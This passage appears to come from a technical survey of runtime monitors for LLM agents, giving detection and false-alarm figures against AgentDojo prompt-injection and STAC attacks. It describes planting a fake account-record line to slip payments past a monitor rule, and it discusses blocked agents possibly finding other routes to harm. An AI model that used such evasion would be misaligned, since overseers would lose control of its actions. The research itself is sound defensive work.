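- operating a device or changing its settings

They wrote the rules in a temporal logic that can also compare data and measure time, and checked recorded traces with an existing monitor, MonPoly. The attacks in AgentDojo are instructions planted in emails and other content, while each STAC attack is a chain of calls that look harmless individually.

The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o and 71.8% of the STAC chains, but also 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs. Two other monitors flagged exactly the same STAC chains, so the choice of monitor made no difference to that result. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals because the user gives only one instruction. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore flags every payment, as a list of forbidden words would. On the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks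 but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

A more specific rule worked better. It flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's records. Compared with flagging every payment, this cut false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. (There were only 25 harmless runs, but across all the recorded models the rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 runs.)

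An attacker can defeat this rule by planting one line that looks like an account record. When Kekatos and colleagues did so, 94% of the flagged banking runs passed. They then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had made. After this change, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. A benchmark without this attack would have rated the two versions equal.

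Offline replay can't establish what an agent would do after a block, because the recorded run continues as if nothing had been blocked. A blocked agent might have found another route to the same harm or a permitted way to finish the task. For the same reason, a flag on a harmless run shows only that the monitor might have made the agent less useful. Tether's benchmark results have the same limitation, although its attack test used a live agent.

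The traces also lack timestamps, which rules for long runs often need. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test a rule under which consent to export data expires after 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected one after 48 hours. This shows that its logic can express the rule, but it is weak evidence of how MonPoly would perform in use. The missing approvals are easier to fix. In 52.5% of recorded τ-bench runs, the customer gives permission before the agent changes any data.

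### Several specification languages for one agent

A single language for writing monitors rarely suits every rule. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repairs computer systems after an incident. Temporal logic suits rules that require approval and a recent backup before the repair, while ordinary code is better for checking the destination and content of the agent's report. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, translates activity from different agent frameworks into common events, gives each monitor the event data it needs, and converts the monitors' results into a shared set of verdicts such as "permit" and "reject".

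Ferrando proves that a monitor can give exact answers if and only if any two histories it cannot distinguish have the same correct answer. If the events omit which incident an approval belongs to, the monitor cannot distinguish approval for one repair from approval for another, whatever language the rule is written in. Filtering events can also change a rule's meaning. For example, removing routine diagnostics from the stream makes the rule "a backup within the last six events" more lenient.

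A company can replace one monitor with another without changing any decision if the new one gives the same converted answers in the same situations. These answers include timeouts, so a correct but slower monitor may not be a safe replacement.

In long runs, a supervisor must also distinguish attempted actions from completed ones. If it blocks a premature refund but still feeds the attempt to the refund automaton, it will block every later refund, even after the customer authenticates. Ferrando's solution uses one monitor to check the current request against what has actually happened, and another to record the attempt for audits.

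### A new model, a new task or a new tool

OpenShell and Tether need no new proof when the language model changes. OpenShell's prover examines only the policy, and Tether's theorems cover any sequence of actions, whichever model proposes them. This is an advantage over learned Markov chains, which go out of date with a new model. Detection and false-alarm rates still have to be measured again for each new model. When Kekatos and colleagues applied their five rules to runs from 22 models, detection of successful attacks ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%, and false alarms from 16.7% to 34.8%.

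For each new task, someone has to decide again what is sensitive and what the agent may do. With OpenShell, they must revise the permissions and the definition of a forbidden flow, and the solver can then repeat the check automatically. Sistla and colleagues used the same 24 rules for both benchmarks and changed only the labels and the lists of permitted files and hosts. Their theorem holds for any starting labels, so relabelling files needs no new proof, but changing a rule does. Labels are easy to get wrong because an unlabelled file counts as Public. The agent could upload a new, unlabelled customer list without breaking any rule or contradicting any theorem.

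The monitors differ most in how they handle new tools. Tether can handle an unfamiliar command-line program without a description of it, because the program still has to use system calls, whereas Soteria needs a contract for each tool. But if a tool changes a database, Tether needs new abstract actions to track the data inside it, and each new action adds a case to the inductive proofs. The inference for that tool also needs new tests. OpenShell blocks a new online service until someone permits it, and the flow queries then have to be run again with the new permission included.

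The five general rules can stay the same, but someone has to assign each new tool to the right class. Kekatos and colleagues did this by matching keywords in the tools' names, and classified 47 of 54 tools correctly. In an early version, the keyword "ack", meant to identify approvals, also matched the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%, with no change to the rules.
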